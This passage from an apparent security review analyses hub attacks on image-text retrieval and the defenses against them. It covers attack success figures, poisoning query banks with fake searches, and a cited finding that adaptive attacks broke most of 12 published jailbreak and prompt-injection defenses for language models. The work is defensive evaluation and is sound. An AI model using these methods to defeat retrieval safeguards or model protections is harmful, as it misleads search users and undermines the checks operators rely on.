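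Checking groups of documents at upload worked only somewhat better. Two such checks together cut the attacker's share to 4.5 of the ten places. A trained classifier caught only 4.2 percent of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, because honest uploads on an obscure subject look like attacks.

A detector that also looked at demand did work. It flagged groups of recent documents that hardly any query retrieved except the targeted one, whereas a legitimate batch of new documents usually answers many people's questions. It caught all 300 attacks in the test at the same false alarm rate, though Pathak and Sharma expect it to be weaker when the attacker targets a popular question.

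### When the correction is off or out of date

The limit does not apply when the search returns raw similarities. By default, QB-Norm returns them whenever the top result is outside the activation set.

The limit also assumes that the operator computed the item's sum after the item arrived. Suppose the system stores zeros as a new upload's similarities to the bank queries until the next refresh. With 1,000 bank queries, the denominator is then 1,000 for any new upload. A universal hub with a similarity of 0.39 would score 2.44 on every bank query, for a total of 2,441 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues describe this window but didn't measure what an attacker could do with it.

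### Influence over the query bank

An operator may want to fill the bank from search logs because they show what people look for, but anyone who can search can also add to the logs. In principle, an attacker could add queries on other subjects to shrink the targeted subject's share of the bank. An attacker could also add queries that closely match a competitor's item to raise that item's penalty.

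This risk is inferred only from the formulas, and no experiment seems to have tested it for any of the score corrections. The closest source is Pathak and Sharma, who say attackers would likely respond to their demand-based detector with fake queries but didn't test this.

On a busy site, diluting a subject's share of searches should be hard, because halving it takes about as many fake searches as all other users make together. Raising one competitor's penalty probably takes far fewer fake searches. Limiting how many searches each account can contribute would make both attacks harder.

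Bogolin and colleagues built their bank from captions in the training data, which ordinary users can't influence. But a fixed bank misses subjects that appear later, which leaves more room for attacks on those subjects. A reasonable compromise might be a bank with a fixed core and a smaller, slowly changing part drawn from the logs. The gate in Pathak and Sharma's first study similarly takes its threshold from a separate baseline that changes slowly, so that a flood of uploads can't shift it.

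### How little an attacker needs to know about real queries

Attackers rarely have a site's search logs, but they can use captions from other sources instead. Zhang and colleagues built hubs from three other data sets, including AudioCaps, which describes sounds, and CUB-200, which describes birds. They tested these hubs on MS COCO captions with no defense in place.

| Source of the attacker's captions | Universal, R@1 | Universal, R@10 | Word-based, R@1 | Word-based, R@10 | Cluster-based, R@1 | Cluster-based, R@10 |
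|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | 35.8% | 76.8% | 67.1% | 85.7% | 91.1% | 98.7% |
| AudioCaps | 10.6% | 41.9% | 58.9% | 80.2% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| CUB-200 | 4.8% | 23.0% | 18.2% | 47.3% | 71.6% | 94.3% |
| MS COCO itself | 85.1% | 99.0% | 28.6% | 61.7% | 100% | 100% |

A universal hub's success drops quickly as the captions used to build it become less similar to the users' queries as a whole. For a concept-specific hub, the captions only need to be on the right subject. Descriptions of sounds worked as well as descriptions of videos, presumably because both mention many of the same things.

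The test inflates these figures in two ways. For the cluster-based hubs, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outside captions and the MS COCO captions, which served as the real queries, together into 300 groups, so the queries helped determine the groups. They then built each hub from the outside captions in a group and tested it only on the MS COCO captions in the same group. The 91.1 percent shows that a hub captures nearly all queries close to the captions used to build it, but not that an attacker can find such captions for every subject.

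The word-based figures aren't comparable between rows because the hubs in the last row target 100 chosen visual words, while the other rows use whatever words the two data sets share. That probably explains why video captions seem to outperform the real ones. The results also varied widely from word to word, with a standard deviation of about 30 points for both MSR-VTT and AudioCaps.

Concept-specific hubs can also work against an encoder other than the one used to make them. Zhang and colleagues made hubs with ImageBind and tested them on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP with a closely related image encoder. The cluster-based hubs reached an R@1 of 100 percent, and the word-based hubs reached 26.1 percent. An attacker with no similar encoder can instead send trial images to the target's encoder and keep the changes that help, but universal hubs made this way reached an R@1 of only 0.7 to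 5.0 percent after 100,000 trials each.

The attacker also needs fewer queries than the defender. In the main tests, making a concept-specific hub took somewhat more than 20 queries on one subject. The defender needs enough queries on every subject an attacker might choose.

### Why the missing adaptive test matters

Defenses often look strong until someone designs an attack for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts how simple variants of known attacks regularly broke published defenses against adversarial images. It cites a 2018 paper by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner on "obfuscated gradients". A defense obfuscates gradients when it hides the slope that an attack follows but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The attack then fails, but a better search would succeed.

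Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 recent defenses for language models. The defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful content, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. An adapted search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against two defenses that had cut the success rate of a standard set of prompt injections to as little as 1 percent.

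No study published by early December 2026 appears to have optimized hubs directly against QB-Norm, CSLS or the inverted softmax. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work, and Pathak also left for later the case of attackers who move to a new subject each time the defender catches up. The closest existing tests are the adaptive attacks on mutual proximity and on the retrieval-counting gate.

The record of broken defenses applies only partly here, because few of them had a proven limit like that of the inverted softmax. An adapted universal hub is unlikely to regain first place for most searches if the bank is representative and the correction is always on. Adapting cluster-based hubs would help an attacker little, because QB-Norm barely weakens them anyway. Adaptation would probably help most in reaching places below the first, which QB-Norm's default rule doesn't check, and against nearest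 neighbor normalization and CSLS, which lack the limit. Zhang and colleagues expect an adapted attack on nearest neighbor normalization to do even better than their ordinary hubs did.

An attacker can also compute the gradient of the inverted softmax's penalty without an approximation, because the penalty changes smoothly with the item's embedding, unlike the counts in mutual proximity.

Applied to hubs, the standards that Nasr and colleagues set out would require roughly the following:

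- The attacker knows the formula and its settings. The study reports separate results for attackers who know the bank and attackers who have only similar queries, since the limit for new queries depends on this difference.
- The attack aims at the corrected ranking and has ample computing time. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defense as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. An ordinary hub takes only 1,000 optimization steps on one image, so a much longer search is affordable.
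- The study tries several kinds of attack and checks that the adapted ones do at least as well as the ordinary one, which the direct attack on mutual proximity did not.
- Success means reaching the top one, five or ten results for the queries the attacker cares about, with several planted items as well as one.
- The study measures ordinary retrieval at the same settings, so that a correction can't pass by becoming too strong to use.
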